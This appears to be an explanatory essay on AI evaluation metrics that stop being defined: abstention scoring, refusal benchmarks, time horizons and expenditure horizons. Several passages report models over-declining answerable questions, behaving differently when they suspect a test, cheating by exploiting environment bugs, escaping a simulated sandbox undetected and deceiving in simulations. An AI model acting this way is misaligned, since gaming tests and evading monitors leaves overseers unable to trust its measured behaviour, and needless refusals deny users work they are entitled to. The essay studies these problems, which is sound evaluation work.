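The average score from answering is positive when the chance of being right, p, is above the threshold, t, and negative when p is below it, so the model does best by answering only when its confidence is above t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. Answering a question with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.6 points on average, and answering one with a 90% chance would gain 0.6.

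The three models' totals depend heavily on the threshold:

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 200 | 5 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 | −600 | 5 | 0 |

Every question now counts, so model C gets a score of 0 instead of an undefined 0/0. A user can also choose the threshold based on how much harm a wrong answer would do. A quiz player might accept 50%, but a pharmacist would want a much higher threshold.

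The totals above are a little unfair to model A, which answered without being given the threshold. If it could distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones, it would decline more questions at 75% and might still have the higher total. The same problem affects rescoring the SimpleQA results. Under this rule, GPT-4o outscores Claude 3.5 Sonnet only if the threshold is below about 27%, but neither model was given a threshold.

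The rule also doesn't help a poorly calibrated model. A model with 80% confidence that is right half the time will answer at a threshold of 75% and lose an average of one point per question. This is appropriate, since the score is meant to measure calibration as well as knowledge.

### Questions that have no answer

Every question in SimpleQA has an answer, so declining is at best a harmless failure. Some tests include questions that a model should decline. One is *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to the protein-design benchmark of the same name. It gives a model a question and one or more documents, and the model should answer from those documents or decline if they are inadequate.

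Muhamed and colleagues started with answerable questions and had language models introduce one of six kinds of defect:

- Ambiguity: the question asks when "the company" took control of India, and the text mentions both the British and the Dutch East India Companies.
- Contradiction: the text gives revenue as both $10 million and $12 million.
- Missing information: the question asks for a chief executive whose name isn't there.
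- False premise: the question is about a company's Mars division, which doesn't exist.
- Wrong level of detail: the question asks for a city's average income, and the text gives two people's salaries.
- Opinion: the question asks which painting is more beautiful, and the text gives only their dimensions.

Each defect comes in three strengths. At the lowest, a competent reader can still work out the answer, so the model should answer. At the other two, the model should decline and identify the kind of defect. The lowest-strength cases detect models that decline whenever something looks odd.

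The test has one set of 1,600 questions with a single document each and another of 1,506 questions with several documents each. A model that always declined would be right to decline on 67% of the first set and 70% of the second. A single figure for "correct decisions" would therefore make model C look better than it is, just as accuracy can for a classifier that never raises an alarm. Reporting the two kinds of error separately avoids this, as does counting declining as correct only when the model gives the right reason.

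The test covered over 30 models from 2025 and earlier. Some frontier models declined more than 60% of the questions they should have answered, while others confidently answered despite the defects. On the set with several documents, even the best models gave the right reason for declining less than half the time. Neither larger models nor longer reasoning gave better results.

These labels aren't perfect either. Four language models checked the questions and often disagreed about quality, so Muhamed and colleagues kept only those that all four accepted. A human expert then approved 93% of a sample from the first set and 88% of a sample from the second. If about one label in ten is doubtful, differences of a few points between models don't mean much, but declining 60% of answerable questions is far too many to explain by doubtful labels alone.

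### Misbehavior among unsuspecting runs

An alignment test puts a model in an invented situation, often one where it could misbehave, and counts how often it does. Evaluators want to know what the model would do in real use, but a run doesn't show this if the model suspects a test and changes its behavior as a result. One response is to count only the runs in which the model shows no suspicion.

Suppose the model voices suspicion in 96 of 100 runs and behaves well in all of them. Its rate of misbehavior is 0/100 over all runs and 0/4 over the unsuspecting ones. Both are 0%, but they rule out very different things. A standard upper limit is the true rate r at which n clean runs in a row would still happen 5% of the time:

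- (1 − r)^n = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The limit is 3% for 100 runs and 53% for four. If the model had voiced suspicion in all 100 runs, the rate would be 0/0.

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which covers its tests of models before release. Citing that report, the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 says in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of runs in one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The model could consider this without believing it, so suspicion may have affected far fewer runs.

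In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, a METR note, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. They found that recent models can increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looks fake or a task looks like bait. Excluding runs in which a model suspects it is being tested is therefore likely to remove the most runs from the tests where evaluators most need them.

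Running the test more often fixes only part of this. If the model doesn't suspect a test in 4% of runs, an evaluator would need 2,500 runs to get 100 usable ones, which is expensive but possible. But the usable runs aren't a random sample. Suppose half of the scenarios are tempting and half are mild. Without suspicion, the model would misbehave in 20% of the tempting ones and none of the mild ones, or 10% overall. If it recognizes every tempting scenario as a test, all the usable runs will come from mild scenarios, and the measured rate will be 0% however many runs there are.

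#### Deciding which runs are suspicious

The size of the denominator also depends on the definition of suspicion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026, on LessWrong) discusses a stricter definition from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2. An AI investigator examines the model's internal activity, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. By this definition, the share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

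With 43 of 100 runs excluded, 57 clean runs would give an upper limit of 5% instead of 53%. AISI and Anthropic used different scenarios, so their percentages don't contradict each other. But an evaluator could change the limit substantially just by choosing one definition over the other. A drawback of the stricter definition is that the 57 runs it leaves in would include some where the model suspected a test without any visible effect on its choices.

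A single run can also contain both the belief that an internet service is real and the belief that it is not. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) examined models' written reasoning in simulated environments after a security incident at AISI. Most of the models considered, in a majority of runs, whether internet services were simulated, and statements of both beliefs often appeared in the same transcript.

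Evaluators can't easily keep a model from suspecting a test by telling it that the situation is real. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models whose instructions said they were talking to real users still indicated 15% to 55% of the time that they were in an evaluation. Leaving the instructions blank gave similar or higher figures.

#### Whether suspicion changes behavior

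If suspicion has no effect, there is no reason to exclude any runs, and the 3% limit from all 100 still holds. cheema calls this lack of effect evaluation invariance, and complains that Anthropic reports how common awareness is without estimating how much it changes behavior, or in which direction.

The evidence differs between models. *Propensities Please* (2026) put 13 open-weight models into simple scenarios where misbehaving would avert a threat such as shutdown. The models recognized the tests, but none showed signs of behaving well for that reason. They mostly refused on grounds of honesty or misbehaved anyway. *AutoHoney*, a Google DeepMind study that placed such scenarios in four real codebases, found that awareness of a test typically reduced misbehavior, with notable exceptions.

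A small experiment with two of Anthropic's models suggests that the effect of telling a model it is in a benchmark can change from one version to the next. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, took a task on which the models often cheated and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Claude Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single task, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is hard to dismiss as noise.

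Comparing suspicious runs with the rest is less reliable, because the two groups may contain different mixes of models. Suppose suspicion of a test has no effect on two models, one of which deceives people in 30% of runs and the other in 10%, and each does 100 runs. If the first is suspicious in 80 runs and the second in 20, the deception rate is 26% among suspicious runs and 14% among the others. *Trilemma* (2026) encountered this problem in a simulation where each AI agent worked for a different employee. Agents that suspected a test and agents that didn't differed slightly in how often they deceived, mostly because the two groups contained different mixes of models. Suspicion also varied by role, with Dan's agent suspecting a test in 26 of 70 runs and Mary's in only 11.

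A model's suspicion that it is being tested can bias the overall rate in either direction. As *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* explains, a model that recognizes an alignment test may behave better than it would in real use, so the test underestimates misbehavior. But a model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may take actions it would avoid if they had real consequences, so the test overestimates misbehavior.

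### Truncation by death

Medical statisticians have dealt with a similar problem, called truncation by death, for decades. In a trial that measures patients' quality of life after a year, some patients die before the year is up. Their quality of life at one year is undefined, whereas a survivor who lost the questionnaire would have a value that wasn't recorded.

Suppose a trial gives a drug to one group of 100 patients and nothing to a similar group of 100, and measures quality of life from 0 to 100:

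| Patients in each group | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 60 who would survive either way | 80 | 80 |
| 20 who would survive only with the drug | Dead | 40 |
| 20 who would die either way | Dead | Dead |
| Average among survivors | 80 | 70 |

The drug harmed nobody and saved 20 people, but their poor health makes the average quality of life among survivors 10 points lower with the drug than without it. Comparing only the survivors is misleading because the drug affected who survived.

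One of the three standard methods is a combined score, which assigns a value to death. If death counts as 0, the average is 48 without the drug and 56 with it. The drug has the higher average as long as death is scored below 40, the score of the people the drug saved. This conclusion depends on a value judgment, but readers can see the judgment and change it.

Another option is to restrict the comparison to patients who would survive with or without the drug. Their average quality of life is 80 in both groups, so the drug has no effect on it. This is the fairest comparison, but no trial observes it directly, because nobody can know whether a particular survivor in the drug group would have died without the drug.

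*Estimation of Causal Effects via Principal Stratification When Some Outcomes Are Truncated by "Death"* (Zhang and Rubin, 2003) shows how to calculate bounds that account for that uncertainty. If the drug never kills anyone, then 60 of the 80 survivors in the drug group would have lived anyway, since 60 patients survived without it. If these are the 60 healthiest, their average is 80, and if they are the 60 sickest, it is 67. The drug's effect on them is therefore between a loss of 13 points and no change. These bounds cover only the uncertainty about which survivors to compare and, unlike the bounds on ungraded answers, don't assign a quality of life to the dead.

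### The three treatments for AI tests

For unanswered questions, the threshold rule is already a good combined score. It gives "I don't know" a value of 0 and lets the user set the penalty for a mistake. Suspicious runs have no equally natural value. The model in the example passes 100% of its runs if the evaluator counts suspicious runs as passes, and 4% if they count as failures. Counting them as failures would also give developers a reason to train models not to mention their suspicions, even though the models would still have them. The plain rate over all runs is at least well defined, as long as it is labeled as a measure of behavior in tests.

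For questions, restricting the comparison to those both models attempted works better, but it can discard usable data. Models A and B can be compared fairly only on the five questions that both attempted, and model C shares no questions with either. Muhamed and colleagues used a version of this idea for their single-document set, starting from 100 questions whose original form every frontier model in the study could answer. They could therefore attribute any later failure to the defect rather than to a hard question, but the results don't carry over to hard questions.

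An evaluator could limit a comparison of two models to scenarios that neither suspects. If one model is unsuspecting in 60 of 100 scenarios and the other in four, at most four scenarios remain. peralice's design avoids this loss by running the same task with and without one line and keeping every run. However, it measures what happens when suspicion increases. It doesn't give the rate without suspicion, because the runs without the line may already have contained some.

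Bounds are easy to compute for both. If model B had to answer everything, its accuracy could be anywhere from 0.5% to 100%. For the two SimpleQA models, the range is 38.2% to 39.2% for GPT-4o and 28.9% to 63.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so we can't tell from the test which would have answered more questions correctly if neither could decline. Unlike a doctor, the evaluator can remedy this by asking again and insisting on an answer.

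In the 100 clean runs, the share in which the model would have misbehaved without suspicion could be anywhere from 0% to 96%. Assuming that suspicion never makes behavior worse would raise the lower limit to the rate over all runs, but that rate is 0% here. The assumption is also doubtful, because models may act more freely in a simulation. Telling models that they are in real use doesn't help either, because they put little trust in instructions that said so. Observing real use is a partial solution. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during deployment alongside tests and adversarial audits. However, serious temptations may be rare in real use.

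AISI's December report also gives a success rate that leaves out refusals. 凤凰网科技 reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, escaped a weakly protected simulated sandbox without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts. For earlier models the figure was below 15%. But Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs, so its success rate over all runs was 16%. The earlier models' rates over all runs can't have been higher than their rates among attempts, so Mythos 5.2 is still ahead, though perhaps by only a point or two. If it had tried in every run, its success rate would have been between 16% and 80%.

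## Time horizons beyond the longest task in the test

A test can also run out of useful cases because the model has become too good for it. This has happened to the 50% time horizon, one of the best-known measures of AI progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it as the time people typically take to complete the tasks on which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a human expert two hours.

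The hours measure the task's difficulty, not how long the model works. When models succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people.

### From human hours to a curve

Kwa and West work at METR, which has kept the measurements going since 2025. The suite it used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. The method, as set out in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has four steps:

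1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.
2. The model attempts each task several times (usually six to eight), and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success on a task of any length.
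4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic curve in the logarithm of the task's length, which simplifies to:

- Chance of success on a task of length t = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50% horizon, since the chance is 1/2 when t equals h. The slope b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and b that make the model's actual passes and failures most likely. Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any other reliability p:

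- p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

Suppose a model has an even chance of completing a 12-hour task, so h is 12 hours, and b is 0.6. For 80% reliability, 1/0.8 − 1 is 0.25, and 0.25^(1/0.6) is about 0.099, so the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours. Someone who needs the model to succeed four times out of five can only give it tasks up to about one-tenth as long.

A model with an even chance of success at a given task length can have very different chances on individual tasks of that length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

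The formula gives a horizon for any reliability, even when the tasks can't support the estimate. On the curve above, the 20% horizon is 121 hours, four times the length of the longest task in the suite. The 99% horizon is 20 seconds. Thomas Kwa wrote for METR in January 2026 that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could pass more than 98%, and every model would have a 99% horizon of zero.

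### A model that passes everything

If a model never fails, it has no finite 50% horizon. Suppose a model passes three tasks, of 1, 8 and 30 hours. With the slope held at 1, we can try different values of h and see how well each explains the results:

| Trial value of h | Chance of passing the 30-hour task | Chance of passing all three |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 77% | 71% |
| 1,000 hours | 97% | 96% |
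| 10,000 hours | 99.7% | 99.6% |

A larger h always fits the results better, so there is no best value. A program that searches for the best value will usually stop when the improvements become tiny and print the value it has reached.

Three passes don't justify reporting "more than 30 hours" either. A model with a horizon of exactly 30 hours would pass a single 30-hour task half the time. If the results are independent, it would pass five such tasks in a row only one time in 32. Even a lower limit on the horizon therefore requires several tasks near the top of the range.

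The UK AI Security Institute says it limits models to 2.5 million tokens because otherwise "success rates are so high that time horizons become impossible to calculate" (quoted in METR 2026, a survey of capability metrics). With the limit, models fail often enough for a time horizon to be calculated, but it describes their performance on a restricted token budget.

The failures also have to be on the longer tasks. If a model failed only a few one-minute tasks, its success curve would rise with task length, and the model would usually succeed on tasks longer than the length at which the curve crossed 50%.

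Fitting a logistic curve hides how close a test is to leaving the time horizon undefined, because any such curve that slopes down eventually crosses 50%, even if far beyond the data. METR also tried local regression, which draws a curve through neighboring data points without assuming an overall shape. When METR simulated extra errors in the task lengths for Claude Opus 4.6, the local curve sometimes never fell to 50%. METR entered "NA" for that method, while the logistic method still gave a horizon in hours.

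### The end of the suite

METR anticipated this problem and expanded its task suite in January 2026. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the number of tasks rose from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. This made the estimates less uncertain. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the 95% interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate with the old suite to 2.3 times with the new one.

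The suite had more long tasks than before, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31. The lengths of the other 26 were estimates by people who hadn't necessarily done the tasks.

The extra room in the test suite lasted about a month. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart in February and, after correcting a curve-fitting mistake in early March, estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be around 24 hours. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* in March that this forecast was much too low, and warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally because the suite was nearly saturated.

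By Cotra's count, Opus 4.6 reliably solved four of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, solved ten some of the time, and never solved the other five. The point where the curve crosses 50% depends on these few tasks, and none of them can show how the model would perform on a 66-hour task.

On May 8, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time. The 24-hour horizon in Cotra's forecast is above that limit, so METR could no longer use this suite to determine whether the forecast was right.

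Running the same tasks again wouldn't help much. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that if attempts were independent, a model's attempts at a task would all have the same result about 60% of the time, but the actual figure is 83%. A seventh attempt would therefore usually have the same result as the first six, and the uncertainty comes mainly from which tasks are in the suite. shash42 made a similar point about the older suite in *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post on LessWrong. Only 14 tasks were in the range of lengths that mattered for the best models at the time, so passing one or two more could raise a model's horizon significantly.

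### Better results, shorter horizon

When a model's time horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite, it also depends on how the model does on very easy tasks. In a March 2026 note, METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. These hypothetical results were strictly better than the real ones, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

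This happens because a logistic curve has only two adjustable numbers, so its two ends can't move separately. The reported horizons imply a slope of about 0.6 for the real results and about 0.95 for the altered ones, which gives these chances of success:

| Task length | Real results (h = 12 hours, b = 0.6) | All short tasks passed (h = 9 hours, b = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
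| 15 minutes | 91% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 89% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 68% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 24% |

Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that should be trivial. A failure on a one-minute task is less than one-seventh as likely under the steeper curve as under the shallower one, so a few such failures are enough to rule out the steeper curve. The fit becomes shallower and takes longer to fall to 50%. If the suite had many tasks of 50 or 100 hours, failures on those would lower the curve again. Without them, occasional failures on easy tasks can add three hours to a model's time horizon.

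METR tried other curves that allow for occasional careless failures or assume no particular shape. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model best predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting. This suggests that METR's usual method, which estimates a separate slope for each model, was partly fitting noise.

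Other choices made as much difference to Opus 4.6 as the shape of the curve:

| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12.0 hours |
| Without the tasks that METR has published | 7.2 hours |
| Corrected for errors in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Both changes | 5.3 hours |

About 15% of the tasks are public, so a model could have trained on them. Anthropic told METR that Opus 4.6 had not. METR attributes the drop in Opus 4.6's horizon when the public tasks are left out mainly to a few machine-learning tasks that suit the model unusually well. For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changed the horizon by only 5% to 10%.

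The correction for task lengths is more speculative. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses are within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest therefore probably include many whose lengths were overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. To estimate by how much, METR added more error to the task lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. It couldn't rule out any correction from zero to 60%.

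Most of these changes lower the estimate, so their effects aren't only random noise. But some reasonable changes raise it. METR ignores attempts in which the human expert gave up or got the task wrong, even though such an attempt suggests that the task takes longer than the expert spent on it. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for these failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

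Opus 4.6's horizon still reflects its measured performance, because the suite includes tasks longer than 12 hours and the model fails some of them. No task in the suite is as long as 66 hours, so a horizon of that length would come from the assumed curve rather than from anything the model had done.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced horizons on both sides of that line from a single set of runs. The model often cheated, which for METR means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallowed. Its detected rate of cheating was higher than that of any public model METR had evaluated in the same setup. The horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with those runs:

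| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Counting cheating as failure is right for measuring how often the model completes tasks as instructed. But it may understate what the model could do, because a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to solve the task properly. Counting cheating as success would make sense only if the user didn't care how the model got its result.

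Leaving out the runs gives the least usable answer. It is also not neutral, because the model's own behavior decides which cases remain, as with the unsuspecting runs in alignment tests. The exclusion left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about the horizon. The upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

The first and last rows, which count every disputed run as a failure and as a success respectively, aren't guaranteed to give the lowest and highest possible horizons. An extra pass on a short task can lower the fitted horizon, as the altered results for Opus 4.6 showed, so some mixture of labels could give a horizon below 11.3 hours or above the highest figure.

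METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That seems a sensible way to judge the risk from a model whose horizon can't be measured. But if evaluators use the trend to help decide which results are believable, those results aren't independent evidence for the trend.

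### Longer tasks

The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, which METR did in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, the updated suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

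Adding longer tasks temporarily brings the horizon back within the tested range. Horizons measured with the January suite had been doubling every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, making the longest task ten times as long would keep horizons within the range for about 14 more months.

Measuring human times also becomes impractical as tasks get longer. METR usually has about four people attempt a task. For a 300-hour task, that would take 1,200 hours of skilled work, or seven to eight weeks per person. Most of the 31 long tasks in the January suite already relied on estimated human times. If nearly all of the longest tasks do, the horizon will be within the tested range but based mostly on estimates.

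Open-ended tasks have a further problem, because a program can't always tell whether the model succeeded. In one new task, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These tasks are closer to real research than a coding exercise with automatic tests, but whether a model passes depends on someone's opinion. If every model fails a task, the results also can't be used to compare them.

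### A horizon in dollars

In July, METR (2026) proposed a different kind of horizon, the expenditure horizon, for problems where the result is a matter of degree. It is the largest budget at which an AI agent makes at least as much progress on a problem as people would with the same money. The measure depends on a pattern in earlier tests, where agents made quick progress on small budgets and then stalled, while people kept improving.

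METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Two prolific contributors suggested that speeding up the training by another 1% takes about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. METR then gave agents about $10,000 each, including the cost of their experiments, and had them start from a record of 85.56 seconds.

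Suppose an agent quickly finds a 1.2% improvement and then gets stuck. People would need 1.2 × $2,500, or $3,000, to do as well, so the agent's expenditure horizon is $3,000. With a larger budget, people would do better than the agent.

The actual horizons were between zero and about $3,000. The apparent progress by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 was noise, and it disappeared when METR tested their final versions again. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports real gains of about 1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. It also puts the total human effort on the speedrun at about $250,000, so agents working alone had saved people very little on this problem.

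The $2,500 estimate for the cost of a 1% improvement is very uncertain. If the true cost were $5,000, the horizon in the example would double to $6,000, even though the agent found the same 1.2% improvement. Comparisons between agents are more reliable than the dollar value, because the same error would affect every agent's horizon in roughly the same proportion.

This measure avoids two weaknesses of the time horizon. It doesn't need a separate task at every length, because one problem can use almost any budget. It also scores a 1.5% gain above a 1% gain, whereas both might fall short of a pass mark. But a single problem can't represent AI research in general, and METR doesn't know whether the developers had trained their models on this one.

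The expenditure horizon can also become undefined, as METR acknowledges. If an agent could keep finding improvements at $2,000 per 1%, it would beat people at every budget, and the two curves would never cross. An evaluator could still report the agent's cost per 1%, or divide the human cost of a given improvement by the agent's. Here that ratio would be 2,500/2,000, or 1.25.

Several other measures in METR's survey have similar limits. The cost of reaching a fixed score is finite only if the model can reach that score. Another measure is the score at which a model levels off, which doesn't exist if more spending always brings more progress.

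### Whether an hour always means the same thing

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, an assumption that affects the whole scale. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian examined it by estimating the relationship from the data instead, using one flexible curve shared by 26 models.

Over most of the range, difficulty for AI rose with task length roughly as METR assumed, but it barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart.

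The new curve predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the standard one by all 12 measures. Horizons between 2 and 15 minutes changed the most, and some moved outside METR's original 95% intervals. The new curve made almost no difference for the strongest models.

The strongest models' horizons could still be unreliable, because the same thing could happen beyond the longest task in the test. If 300-hour tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 30-hour tasks, a slight improvement could raise a model's horizon tenfold. If difficulty rose steeply instead, a large improvement would barely raise it. Nguyen and Fithian warn that there is no reason to assume the relationship between length and difficulty stays the same for longer tasks, and that a check using METR's curve alone wouldn't detect a change.

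They also estimated each model's ability directly from the tasks it passed, without converting the result into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's horizons therefore seem to measure ability on these tasks well, even where the label in minutes or hours is misleading.

### What happens to the trend

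Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Kwa argued in January that this growth was the most important result of the original paper, rather than any one model's horizon. He didn't know whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, but horizons have grown by a factor of thousands since 2019, so an error of that size has little effect on the long-run rate.

We can check this with Opus 4.6. The table draws a straight line from an earlier model to Opus 4.6, on a scale where each doubling has the same height. It assumes that GPT-2 had a horizon of 3 seconds in February 2019 and uses METR's estimate of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025:

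| Horizon of Opus 4.6 in February 2026 | Doubling time since GPT-2 | Doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 6.6 months | 5.0 months |
| 12 hours | 6.1 months | 3.3 months |
| 66 hours | 5.2 months | 2.0 months |

The highest horizon estimate is more than 12 times the lowest, but the doubling time over seven years changes by less than a month and a half. Over a single year, the same uncertainty could mean a doubling time of five months or two. So the long-run trend holds despite the problems at the upper end of the test suite, but claims that progress has recently sped up are much less certain.

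More careful analyses give similar results. ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Whether METR tended to give harder tasks to stronger experts remains untested. If it did, the longest tasks would appear too short compared with the others, and the doubling time itself could be wrong.

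METR's own change of suite also affected the recent trend more than the long one. With the older models' horizons carried over, the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that the agreement over the longer period is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two suites share 155 tasks.

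All of this concerns growth up to early 2026. If horizons had kept doubling every 131 days after Opus 4.6, the best model would have had a horizon of about 55 hours by December. Nobody could have checked that with the January suite, because its longest task is little more than half that long.

People still extrapolate time horizons beyond the longest task in the test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used an estimate that converts scores on other benchmarks into METR's scale and put the best models' 80% horizon at 26.7 hours in September 2026. This was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own internal work and 177 times Google's, which implies real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam concludes that the charts badly overstate both what AI can do now and how fast it is improving.

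The gap is large, but it combines two differences. First, the 26.7 hours are an extrapolation. With a slope of 0.6, they would correspond to a 50% horizon about nine times the length of the longest task in the January suite. Second, work inside a company is messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR had already found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight than for software tasks. A hundredfold gap could therefore arise even if every horizon on the chart were correct for the tasks in the suite. Naam's stronger evidence is that OpenAI's internal horizon also rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

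## How to detect that a metric has lost its meaning

Software rarely warns that a metric is undefined, so evaluators have to look for the failure. Eight checks would have caught most of the cases so far. Some take minutes and use existing results, while others need new model runs or labels.

### Record the domain and the coverage

Before measuring anything, an evaluator can write down which systems, inputs and outcomes the metric is for, and what the code will do with anything else. Any case outside that scope is then a warning that the metric may have lost its meaning. METR described a limit of this kind when it warned that its January suite couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, but it published the warning only when it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart.

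Each metric needs its own statement of which cases it covers, because one metric can be defined for a case when another is not. *AbstRAG* (2026), a paper on document retrieval, has a written policy for questions on which the documents contain no evidence. It excludes them from the denominator of the retrieval score, because there was nothing to retrieve, but keeps them in the answer score, where declining to answer is correct.

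Writing such a statement takes an hour or so. It misses any condition that nobody has thought of.

Coverage should appear beside every rate. *EntityBench* (2026), a test of whether AI-generated videos keep characters and objects looking the same from shot to shot, stores three counts with each score:

- items evaluated
- items whose evaluation crashed
- items skipped for a good reason, such as a character who appears in only one shot

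If the first count is zero, the score is "None", not 0. *Relic* (2026), a study of AI agents working in teams, similarly records a failed task as 0 and an inapplicable rate as NA.

Low coverage is a warning sign, and so is coverage that differs between the systems being compared. Of the three models that took the factual test, one answered 100% of its attempted questions correctly but attempted only five of 1,000. The program already has these counts, so reporting them takes almost no extra work, but it doesn't correct the score. EntityBench averages only over the items it could evaluate, so a video generator that crashes on the hardest episodes could still score too well. A metric can also be undefined when coverage is complete, as when someone compares perplexities across tokenizers.

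### Fill the gaps and vary the analysis

When outcomes are missing or labels are disputed, an evaluator can fill them in to favor one model, then the other. If the ranking changes, that is a warning sign that the metric has lost its meaning. For the two models with 60 disputed prompts, counting 11 of those prompts as benign was enough to reverse the ranking.

Two models' worst-case bounds can overlap even when one model scores higher under every possible answer key. Suppose 20 of 100 questions have no agreed answer, and both models give identical replies to those 20. On the other 80, model A gets 60 right and model B gets 50. The bounds are 60% to 80% for A and 50% to 70% for B, but A is always ahead by ten points because any answer to the disputed questions that helps A helps B equally. The evaluator should therefore score both models against the same filled-in labels and look at the difference.

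This takes a few extra runs of the scoring script. It misses errors in labels that look settled, and if there are many gaps, it will flag nearly every comparison.

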